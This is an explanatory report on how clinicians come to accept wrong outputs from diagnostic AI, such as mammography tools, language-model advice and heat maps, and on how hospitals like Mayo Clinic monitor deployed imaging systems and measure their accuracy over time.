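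Less experienced readers sometimes accept a false finding. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, on 20 brain-vessel scans with and without software. On some scans, the software marked harmless variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in seven with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

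Experience therefore seems to protect better against false findings than against missed disease. This is plausible because an expert can look at a mark and recognise a harmless loop of artery, but has no mark to examine when the system misses a cancer. A false finding may also be corrected later, since the patient usually has another test, whereas a patient whose cancer is missed goes home without further tests.

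Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set their thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. But marks take time to review. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on a case with four or more. Readers could also learn to ignore the software if false marks were very frequent, though the experiment was too short to test that.

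### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that such assured wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Several trials have tested whether doctors notice errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnosis, the evidence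 for it and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's averages understate the effect of an error because three of its six cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the control group on those three cases, it named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Part of this gap is the loss of helpful advice, since the control group had sound advice rather than none.

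In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of 46 physicians working in dermatology to 16 multiple-choice questions each before showing them a language model's answers. The physicians then saw the model's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. The model's errors were ones it made itself, not ones planted by the researchers. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the model's and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

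In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The split does not prove that citations changed the physicians' minds, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, and someone already half persuaded by the model might read an ambiguous passage more generously. Still, citations are supposed to let physicians check an answer, and these physicians had looked at the sources before abandoning a correct one of their own. They also rejected correct advice in about a third of the cases where they had started out wrong, so scepticism alone would not have served them well.

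### Why clinicians follow a wrong output

One explanation is that the readers search less when they use the software. Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and counted fixations, the pauses in which the gaze rests on one spot. On cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without the software and 0.44 with it. On images of healthy women with false marks, fixations were slightly shorter with the software, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the team as finding no change in fixation where the software was right.

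The drop in fixations fits the explanation, but at 0.03 per second it amounts to about one fewer every half minute, which hardly seems enough to account for nearly half of the cancers that readers had found alone. Where readers looked may matter more than how often. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 breast examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes. Their overall accuracy improved, but the same habit would be harmful when the cancer lies outside the flagged area.

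A clinician may also reach the right conclusion and then abandon it under the pull of a suggested answer, which psychologists call anchoring. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had already made a correct rating changed it to match a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (34%). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the same effect in pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, the pathologists moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 (7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This 7% can't be compared directly with Milan's 34% because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

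In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram rating after seeing an AI result. Some said that the AI result had alerted them to something they had overlooked, and a similar number said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An audit that records the changed rating but not the reason would not show whether a clinician had looked again or simply deferred to the AI.

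The explanation that clinicians miss errors because they rarely expect them has the least direct evidence. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), makes this point about cancer in a screening population, where prevalence is about 0.4%. By the same reasoning, a radiologist whose software is nearly always right would be poorly prepared to notice when it is wrong. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser is similarly concerned that experienced readers who are used to good software might overlook a decline in its performance after an update. Most of the experiments can't test this explanation, because they show clinicians an error every few cases.

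### Do explanations help?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing clinicians why a model reached its answer helps them notice when the reason is bad. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. Half of the participants also saw heat maps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the X-ray influenced the prediction.

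The biased models relied on shortcuts. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction.

| Prediction shown | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, no heat map | Change with heat map |
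|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but its result is compatible with anything from slight harm to recovery of more than half the loss. Participants saw only a few cases, so clinicians who used such maps daily might still learn to read them.

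A study of brain scans also produced a null result, though it measured ordinary accuracy rather than detection of planted errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

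The Milan experiment instead found a large benefit from heat maps. Among radiologists who saw the recommendation first, the share of readings in which they followed a wrong one fell from 36.1% to 17.8%. Among those who rated the mammogram first, harmful revisions fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. Specialists in breast imaging may be better at interpreting heat maps on mammograms than hospital generalists are on chest X-rays. But the heat maps came in the last of three rounds with the same 200 mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also had only six participants, compared with 457 in the American trial. Pesapane himself warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

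Written explanations have had similarly mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities or a step-by-step argument. Radiologists who received the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

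Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step argument helps radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with an argument and 25% to 31% of the time when it came as a single answer, so the argument did not make them noticeably harder to mislead. The model was also right slightly more often when it had to set out its reasoning, on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the argument no longer had a significant effect.

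More worryingly, radiologists who received the ranked list adopted its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, although the list showed four alternatives. The list may have looked like careful work because it resembles the way doctors already reason about a diagnosis. The exact rates are unreliable because they cover only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and not always the same ones.

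### Confidence signals, order of reading and training

Software could also show users when to be careful. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggested displaying the probability of each output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version with 72 physicians who had received AI training. All of them saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three other language models produced the ratings.

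Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial was randomised and the result is encouraging, but the benchmark figure and the light were tested together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because the researchers had inserted them and no model had produced them on its own. When several models make the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer, and a physician might then check that answer less carefully than with no light.

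Many experts recommend that clinicians form their own judgement before opening the output. Pesapane puts this first in his advice to trainees and says it is the protection against anchoring that takes the least effort. His own experiment gives the advice little support. Radiologists went wrong in 34% of readings when they had rated the mammogram first and in 36% when they had not. If anything, this comparison makes rating first look more effective than it is, because the 36% includes some errors that the radiologists would have made anyway, while the 34% counts only correct ratings that they abandoned.

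Readers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also interpreted X-rays before seeing a heat map and the AI's decision. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. The result supports consulting AI at either point but does not show which is safer when the AI is wrong.

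Reading a scan before seeing the software's output also leaves a record of the clinician's initial judgment. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether the clinician used the output to correct a mistake or abandoned a right answer because of it. But making two decisions on every scan slows radiologists down, which loses some of the speed for which the hospital probably bought the software.

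There is even less evidence on training. Everyone in the 2025 Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. It also provides little evidence about narrower lessons, such as showing radiologists twenty cancers missed by the product they use. Pesapane recommends that clinicians write a line whenever they disagree with the software. These notes would supply cases for such lessons, but he presents no trial of the method.

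### Loss of skill

A clinician must be able to find a cancer without help to catch one that AI has missed. A Polish colonoscopy study raised the concern that regular use of AI weakens this ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, whose work Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after their centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the video during the examination.

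The study covered 1,443 such colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres, according to The Decoder. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors had been working with AI.

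A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and no group of centres carried on without it. The detection rate could have fallen anyway if the number of patients per day had risen or the reasons for referral had changed during the same months. Once the software was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. The mix of patients matters a great deal, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not for unrecorded differences.

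Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have looked less carefully because they had grown used to its help, a habit that could reverse more quickly than a loss of skill. The study also involved a single product and only highly experienced doctors, so the result for trainees could be better or worse. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's findings as reassuring and argues that doctors may learn from the software over time.

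For monitoring, the more important measurement would be how often doctors find growths that the software misses, before and after they have used it for a long time. The Polish data suggest that doctors could get worse at this, but the figures don't measure it because they come from examinations with the software off.

### From the laboratory to the hospital

In most of these experiments, clinicians met wrong outputs far more often than they would in a hospital.

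| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, mammogram ratings | 12 of 50 (24%) | Invented |
| 6 radiologists in Milan, mammogram ratings | 60 of 200 (30%) | Invented |
| 13 family doctors, simulated consultations | 51 of 140 (36%) | Real, on difficult cases |
| 10 screening readers, mammograms | 28 of 60 (47%) | Real, chosen for the test |
| 44 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6 (50%) | Invented |
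| Pathologists, lung tissue | 120 of 5,264 (2%) | Real |

The last row comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve of these, or one in ten, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. In Milan, radiologists abandoned a correct rating for a wrong recommendation about one time in three.

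The pathologists did better than the radiologists, though they should have done worse if rare errors made clinicians much less watchful. This comparison is not conclusive, because the tasks were different and the model's real errors may have been easier to recognise than errors that researchers had designed to look plausible. It does show that a rate from one experiment can be several times too high or too low for another setting. Even when clinicians accept a high proportion of wrong outputs, the damage is limited if errors are rare. In the lung trial, harm of this kind occurred in 0.2% of all observations.

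Readers also seem to adjust to the mix of patients, and test sets contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI found far more of the cancers than the original screening doctors had, but also raised many more false alarms. Laboratory readers who expect cancer may therefore catch more of the software's misses than they would in routine screening. However, they had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which would have helped them spot changes.

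Clinicians' beliefs about the software and the consequences of a mistake also affect how often they notice errors. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment were using a fictitious product they had no experience with, while hospital staff may have learned over months which of their software's outputs to doubt. No patient was harmed if the radiologists accepted a bad suggestion. Dratsch told RSNA that people who feel accountable for their decisions show less automation bias. If so, a radiologist should do better when signing real reports than in an experiment. However, interruptions and long lists in hospitals could make performance worse.

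Direct evidence from patient care is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A chatbot prepared an assessment for some of them before they saw a specialist. A classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received an assessment from those of doctors who had not, so the doctors had evidently not copied the chatbot's text wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, and notes that look independent don't show whether a doctor would have noticed one.

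A hospital could measure how often its own radiologists notice wrong outputs by planting test cases in the normal reading list. Each case would be an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis, shown with a deliberately wrong output. None of the experiments described here tried this in routine care, so its effect on vigilance is unknown. A useful estimate would require a fair number of cases. If radiologists caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. Staff would have to know that test cases exist, but not which ones they are, and the hospital would have to keep all planted results out of patients' records.

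## How do hospitals watch a system from week to week?

Routine monitoring relies mostly on records that ordinary work already produces, such as how many scans the software processed, which runs crashed, what staff complained about and which results they rejected. These records don't measure accuracy directly, but they take little effort to collect, and a sudden change in one of them is a reason to investigate.

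### Mayo Clinic's daily, weekly and yearly checks

Cook and colleagues describe the monitoring of 17 imaging systems at Mayo. They found few, if any, earlier accounts of practical experience with monitoring in radiology. Mayo put its first model into full use in November 2019, but serious monitoring began only in the spring of 2024, when the team started to write a plan for each model. Until then, the team often learned of a missing result from a radiologist who was waiting to finish a report.

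| Interval | What Mayo checks | Who looks | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, memory use, error tickets | IT staff | An automatic email or a new ticket |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, scanner settings, patients' characteristics | The AI team, with dashboards for managers and the clinicians who proposed each model | A count outside its usual limits, a new scanner model or a setting outside the known range |
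| Yearly | The year's data and users' comments | The AI team, as the radiology AI committee requires | A pattern among the failures or a request from users |

An error ticket is a report that a staff member files in the hospital's help-desk software. The software sorts tickets by severity. IT staff then ask the sender what happened, compare it with what the model should have done, and look for the cause. They tell the sender when they have resolved the problem.

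At Mayo, radiologists review the output of four models in a viewer with three buttons. "Accept" sends the result to the image archive, and the radiologist can then add its measurements to the report. "Rework" sends it to imaging specialists for correction. "Reject" is usually for scans that are too noisy to measure, so a rise in rejections may be due to worse scans rather than a worse model. For four other models, imaging specialists check the outlines and correct any errors before a clinician sees them. Staff also review the output of the remaining nine models, but Mayo keeps no formal record of their decisions.

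Hospitals can't easily tell how often anyone uses a model. Counting runs overstates use, because models process scans automatically whether or not anybody wants the result. Counting button clicks is probably the best measure, but it understates use, because a radiologist can read a result without clicking. Two models run when a doctor orders them, but an order produces no result if the radiologist then chooses the wrong scanning protocol. Searching reports for mentions of the model misses uses such as noise reduction, which radiologists seldom write about.

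### Two models that stopped running

Each week the Mayo team receives an email listing how many times each model ran. The team also plots these counts on control charts, with limits calculated from earlier years' counts. For two models, the weekly count fell to zero.

In one case, a model that maps nerve fibres on MRI scans stopped receiving scans automatically. The team checked the incoming scans and found no series with the expected description. The MRI technologists confirmed that the description had changed. The team ran the model on request while they rewrote the routing rules, which restored automatic delivery.

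The other model outlined the prostate for planning radiotherapy. Its scans still had the right description, but a change elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems had made routing them impossible. The clinician who had proposed the model pointed out that Mayo already used an alternative for other purposes, so the team retired the old one instead of repairing it.

These failures were easy to see only because Mayo charts each model separately. Its body-composition model runs about 8,160 times a week and accounts for 78% of all runs, while the nerve-fibre model runs 29 times, so the failures would barely have changed a chart of total runs. A rarely used model can also have a week with no runs when nothing is wrong. If scans arrive independently, a model that averages three runs a week will have none in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year.

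A partial failure would also be harder to spot. If the description had changed on only one of five MRI scanners, the nerve-fibre model would have lost about six of its 29 weekly runs, which is close to the ordinary variation between weeks. A hospital could instead compare the number of runs with the number of scans that should have reached the model. It would need to get that second number from a separate source, such as its booking system, because a count based on the same description would fall too.

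### Crashes on new CT scanners

During 2024, Mayo's model for outlining the arteries of the head and neck crashed more and more often. The imaging specialists filed tickets, but each case looked unique and the IT staff could not find a common cause. The monthly failure rate rose through much of the year, while the running average stayed below 5%. The running average responded slowly because it included the earlier, better months, so anyone who watched only that figure would have seen little reason for concern.

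The team found the cause at the annual review, when it could compare the year's failed runs with the successful ones. Most of the failures occurred on scans from photon-counting CT scanners, a new type with a more sensitive detector. But the model processed many scans from these machines successfully, so the scanner type alone did not explain the crashes. The failures occurred on images with unusually high pixel counts and very thin slices, which the new scanners often produce. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has four times as many pixels as one of 512 by 512, and halving the slice thickness doubles the number of slices, so a scan with both can contain eight times as much data.

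The model often ran for more than an hour on large scans before crashing, while a specialist could typically outline a scan by hand in 44 minutes. After checking with the clinicians involved, the team stopped sending the model images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. It also began work on a new model for these scans.

The new rule reduced crashes and delays. It also removed the most difficult scans from the failure rate, although those patients still get no automatic outline. A hospital that adopts such a rule should also count the excluded scans, or it may mistake the lower failure rate for an improvement in the model. It could probably also find a problem like this sooner by splitting the monthly failure rate by scanner type.

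### Errors that only a person can see

Both investigations began with a missing output. The other problems Cook and colleagues describe in detail were a new user's clicks on the wrong model's results, which appeared as a spike on a weekly chart, and requests to extend a popular model to more types of scan. None of these problems was a silent failure, but such failures may not be rare at Mayo. Its automatic alerts respond to crashes, memory use and unfamiliar scanner settings, so the team usually learns of a silent failure only when someone sees the output and files a ticket.

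Mayo has better evidence for three of its outlining models because it keeps the specialists' corrected outlines. At the annual review, the team compares each model outline with the corrected one using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. If the model outlines 100 pixels, the specialist outlines 120, and 90 are in both, the coefficient is 180 ÷ 220, or 0.82. A perfect match scores 1. The team can then check whether scores are lower for particular scanner settings. This method reuses the specialists' corrections but saves no human work, because a person must still inspect and correct each outline first.

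### What an override rate can show

Other signals come from the way clinicians respond to the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of overrides, the rate of IT tickets, the frequency of alerts and the time staff take to deal with each output. It recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams review these signals weekly or monthly, and again after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. The reviewers must decide whether a change is random variation, a fault in the model or the result of another cause, such as a confusing screen or an overworked department.

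Override rates are especially easy to misread because they depend on the clinicians as well as the software. Suppose a bleed detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists reject 70 of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones. The override rate is 7%. If the software later gets 140 of 1,000 scans wrong and the radiologists, now less watchful, catch only half of the errors, they still reject 70 outputs. The override rate remains 7%, but the number of errors they accept has risen from 30 to 70.

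A cluster of overrides is more informative than the overall rate. If one radiologist rejects far more outputs than colleagues who read similar scans, the cause is probably that person or their training. If everyone starts rejecting outputs from one scanner in the same week, the scanner is the obvious thing to check. A hospital can make these comparisons only if it records the user, the scanner and the software version with each decision.

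### Stanford's framework and a sample plan

A framework in use at Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, puts more emphasis than Mayo's programme on deciding in advance how to respond to the signals a hospital collects. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into three parts. System integrity concerns whether the software is running without errors and whether changes to the surrounding computer systems have affected it. Performance concerns whether its outputs remain accurate as medical practice and patients change, and impact concerns whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For each system, the hospital writes a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond and how.

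The following plan applies this form to an imaginary bleed detector in an emergency department that does 1,000 head scans a month, 30% of which show a bleed. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from Stanford.

| Part | Metric | Review date | Responsible person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of booked head scans with a software result within five minutes | Daily, by automatic alert | On-call imaging engineer | Below 95%: warn radiologists that some unflagged scans may be unprocessed, then check routing |
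| System integrity | Scanner models, settings and series labels | Every Monday | Imaging engineer | Any new value: ask a radiologist to inspect the output on 20 recent scans |
| Performance | Share of scans flagged, normally 34% | Every Monday | Data scientist | Outside the control limits: look for a change in patients, scanners or software version |
| Performance | Bleeds that a radiologist reported and the software did not flag | First Monday of each month | Lead neuroradiologist | More than 50% above the average of the first three months: review every miss within a week and ask the AI committee whether to suspend the software |
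| Impact | Median time from scan to report for patients with a bleed | January, April, July and October | Head of emergency radiology | No better than before installation for two quarters: change how staff use the software or end the contract |
| Impact | Error tickets and radiologists' comments | Every January | Chair of the AI committee | Keep, modify or retire the software |

The plan compares missed bleeds with those in the hospital's own first three months, not with the 10% miss rate that the manufacturer measured. A radiologist's report is an imperfect reference diagnosis, so a bleed that both the software and the radiologist miss is not counted. Of 300 bleeds, the detector flags 270 and misses 30. If radiologists confirm all the flagged bleeds but find only 12 of the 30 missed ones, the hospital will record 12 misses among 282 reported bleeds, or 4%. Someone who expected 10% would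 wrongly conclude that the software was performing better than the manufacturer had measured.

Choosing what to measure also involves a compromise between importance and feasibility. At the University of California, San Francisco, a panel scored possible measures on both. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, a measure needed at least 7 for importance but only 5 for feasibility to go forward. A very important measure, such as the number of diseases missed, could still be excluded if nobody can find the data for it.

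The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, recommends that hospitals unable to manage a full plan at least set a review schedule, specify which metrics staff must report and in what format, and set thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using the tool. IHI also cautions that the usual metrics don't fully suit generative systems, because somebody has to judge a text for accuracy, completeness, tone and safety. A hospital could still apply most of the sample plan to software that drafts radiology reports, but it would have no single measure comparable to the count of missed bleeds.

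A written plan does not settle every disagreement. Keyes and colleagues mention that it is difficult to work in large organisations where people have conflicting priorities and define success differently. An emergency department might want to keep a detector that speeds up urgent cases even though the radiologists are tired of its false positives. If the two departments agree on the threshold before installation, they can at least have that argument before either has seen the results.

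### How many hospitals monitor their systems?

The best-known figure comes from a survey of US hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, which a hospital's chief information officer usually completes. It reports that 58.1% of hospitals "conducted postimplementation evaluation and monitoring" in 2024. Among hospitals that used machine learning, 70.7% had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share that had checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

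A US government brief on the same survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of 79% for evaluation or monitoring after installation, according to Healthcare Dive. This figure and the 58.1% from Huang and colleagues may have different denominators. Between 71% and 76% of hospitals had such models, depending on the analysis, and 79% of that group is 56% to 60% of all hospitals. But Huang and colleagues give their figure directly after others that cover only hospitals using machine learning. If it covers the same group, they may have counted only hospitals that monitor all or most of their models, as they did for accuracy, while the government counted hospitals that monitor any. The safest estimate is that roughly three fifths to four fifths of hospitals with these models report some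 monitoring.

Both figures are probably too favourable. Hospitals reported on themselves, and 44.7% of those in the association's survey did not answer the technology questions. The non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to answers from hospitals that resembled them, but this can't correct for differences that weren't measured, such as a hospital's interest in the subject. The survey is also about models built into the electronic health record, including ones for billing and scheduling, so it provides little information about software that reads scans.

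Hospitals may also say they monitor a system when they do very little checking. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, found that most of the institutions they studied used ad hoc methods. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalled that it had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then decided to "just check it once a year at least for right now". A physician at another large health system said that their organisation waited for a time and then compared a tool's performance with the published results. Both organisations could truthfully say in a survey that they monitor their models, and so could Mayo, which gets automatic alerts every day.

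Radiologists described even less monitoring. Chow, Lee and Wu (*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, 2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI system, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method was to compare the software's results on old cases with the radiologists' reports, though much of this experience came from testing before installation. Only one radiologist described using language-processing software to extract diagnoses from reports, which produced a list of disagreements for people to check.

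Sixteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, and they were not a random sample. Chow and colleagues contacted 36 radiologists with an interest or experience in AI, and 17 did not reply. Radiologists with less interest in AI would probably have reported less monitoring. The interviews are consistent with an earlier survey that Chow and colleagues cite, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents in 2022 were not comparing the software's diagnosis with the radiologist's. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues still described most radiology AI in use as lacking robust performance monitoring.

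Meanwhile, the amount of software to monitor has grown. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Hospitals with at least one use had an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the researchers' list. At that average, a hospital that wrote a plan like the one above for each use would have more than 50 metrics to review.

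### Time, missing records and unhelpful vendors

Chow and colleagues most often heard complaints about a lack of time and resources. Only some radiologists had hours set aside for AI projects, and one had done the work "voluntarily without getting paid" and without having the time recognised. In the sample plan, radiologists would disagree with the detector about 82 times a month if they dismissed all 70 of its false positives and found 12 of the bleeds it missed. A second radiologist who spent five minutes on each disagreement would need almost seven hours a month for one product.

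Getting staff to record errors is difficult for the same reason. Several radiologists said that their colleagues did not do it consistently, even when the screen had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the software. One objected that hospitals buy AI to reduce radiologists' work, and that an extra click on every scan defeats the purpose. Another said that people "click the errors rather than the normals", which distorts the results. If radiologists notice 70 errors in 1,000 scans and record half of them, but press "agree" on only one in ten of the other 930, the log will contain 35 disagreements and 93 agreements, an apparent error rate of 27% rather than 7%. If staff then lose interest in recording errors, the rate will fall even if the software has not improved.

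A radiologist who had worked on this problem said that staff kept reporting errors when they regularly heard what was done about their reports, and otherwise went back to their old routine. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with Mayo's practice of telling the sender when a ticket is resolved. Some departments in the interviews made reporting easier with a QR code that opened a short form, or a folder in the image archive where radiologists could save odd cases. These methods are useful for collecting examples, but not for estimating an error rate.

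Vendors varied in how much they helped. One American radiologist had received no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. Others ran into patient privacy rules, because a hospital may be unable to share the scans a manufacturer needs to investigate an error. Radiologists also had no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so it was unclear what they should report to the company. Some hospitals also don't know which company to contact. Huang and colleagues found that the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

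These obstacles are probably greatest in small hospitals. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of their approach are a challenge for health systems with limited resources. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* reports that UW Health, a larger organisation in Wisconsin, maintains dashboards and a governance group from several professions, holds weekly reviews, and records how many of its software licences staff use. The article argues that hospitals which treat this work as ordinary IT overhead may not notice whether their staff can take it on without neglecting other services.

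A small hospital would also get less information from the same work. The sample plan sets its threshold at 50% above the average number of recorded misses. A hospital that typically records 12 misses a month would have a false alarm about once every two years. A hospital with a sixth as many patients would record about two misses a month, and chance alone would take it over the threshold in one month out of seven. A British radiologist suggested that regional imaging networks could pool expertise and build shared sets of test scans. If six small hospitals also pooled their monthly counts, they would record about 12 misses a month between them and have far fewer false alarms, but a fault at only one of them would be harder to detect.

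## How can accuracy be measured when the true diagnosis is late or missing?

A hospital measures accuracy against reference diagnoses, which can take anywhere from minutes to years to arrive. For a suspected bleed in the skull, a radiologist's report may be ready within the hour. If both the software and the radiologist miss a small cancer, it may be diagnosed two years later, perhaps at another hospital, or never. The quickest reference diagnoses are also the most likely to repeat the software's mistakes.

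### Sources of a reference diagnosis

| Source | Usual delay | Cost | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Minutes to a day | Almost nothing, because a radiologist writes it anyway | Missed findings, vague wording, influence of the software's output |
| Expert panel | Weeks | Several specialists' time for every scan | Disease that the image doesn't show |
| Biopsy | Days to weeks | A procedure with some risk to the patient | A needle that misses the abnormal tissue, and no result for patients nobody suspected |
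| Later outcome | Days for sepsis, years for a slow cancer | Staff time to link records, including other hospitals' | Effects of treatment, new disease, patients who have moved away |

Routine reports contain about as many errors as good software makes. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, an expert consensus disagreed with general radiologists' reports on 3.03% of head scans and with the software on 4.17%. The radiologists found 88% of the haemorrhages and the software found 92%. A comparison with the reports alone would have counted every haemorrhage that only the software found as a false positive.

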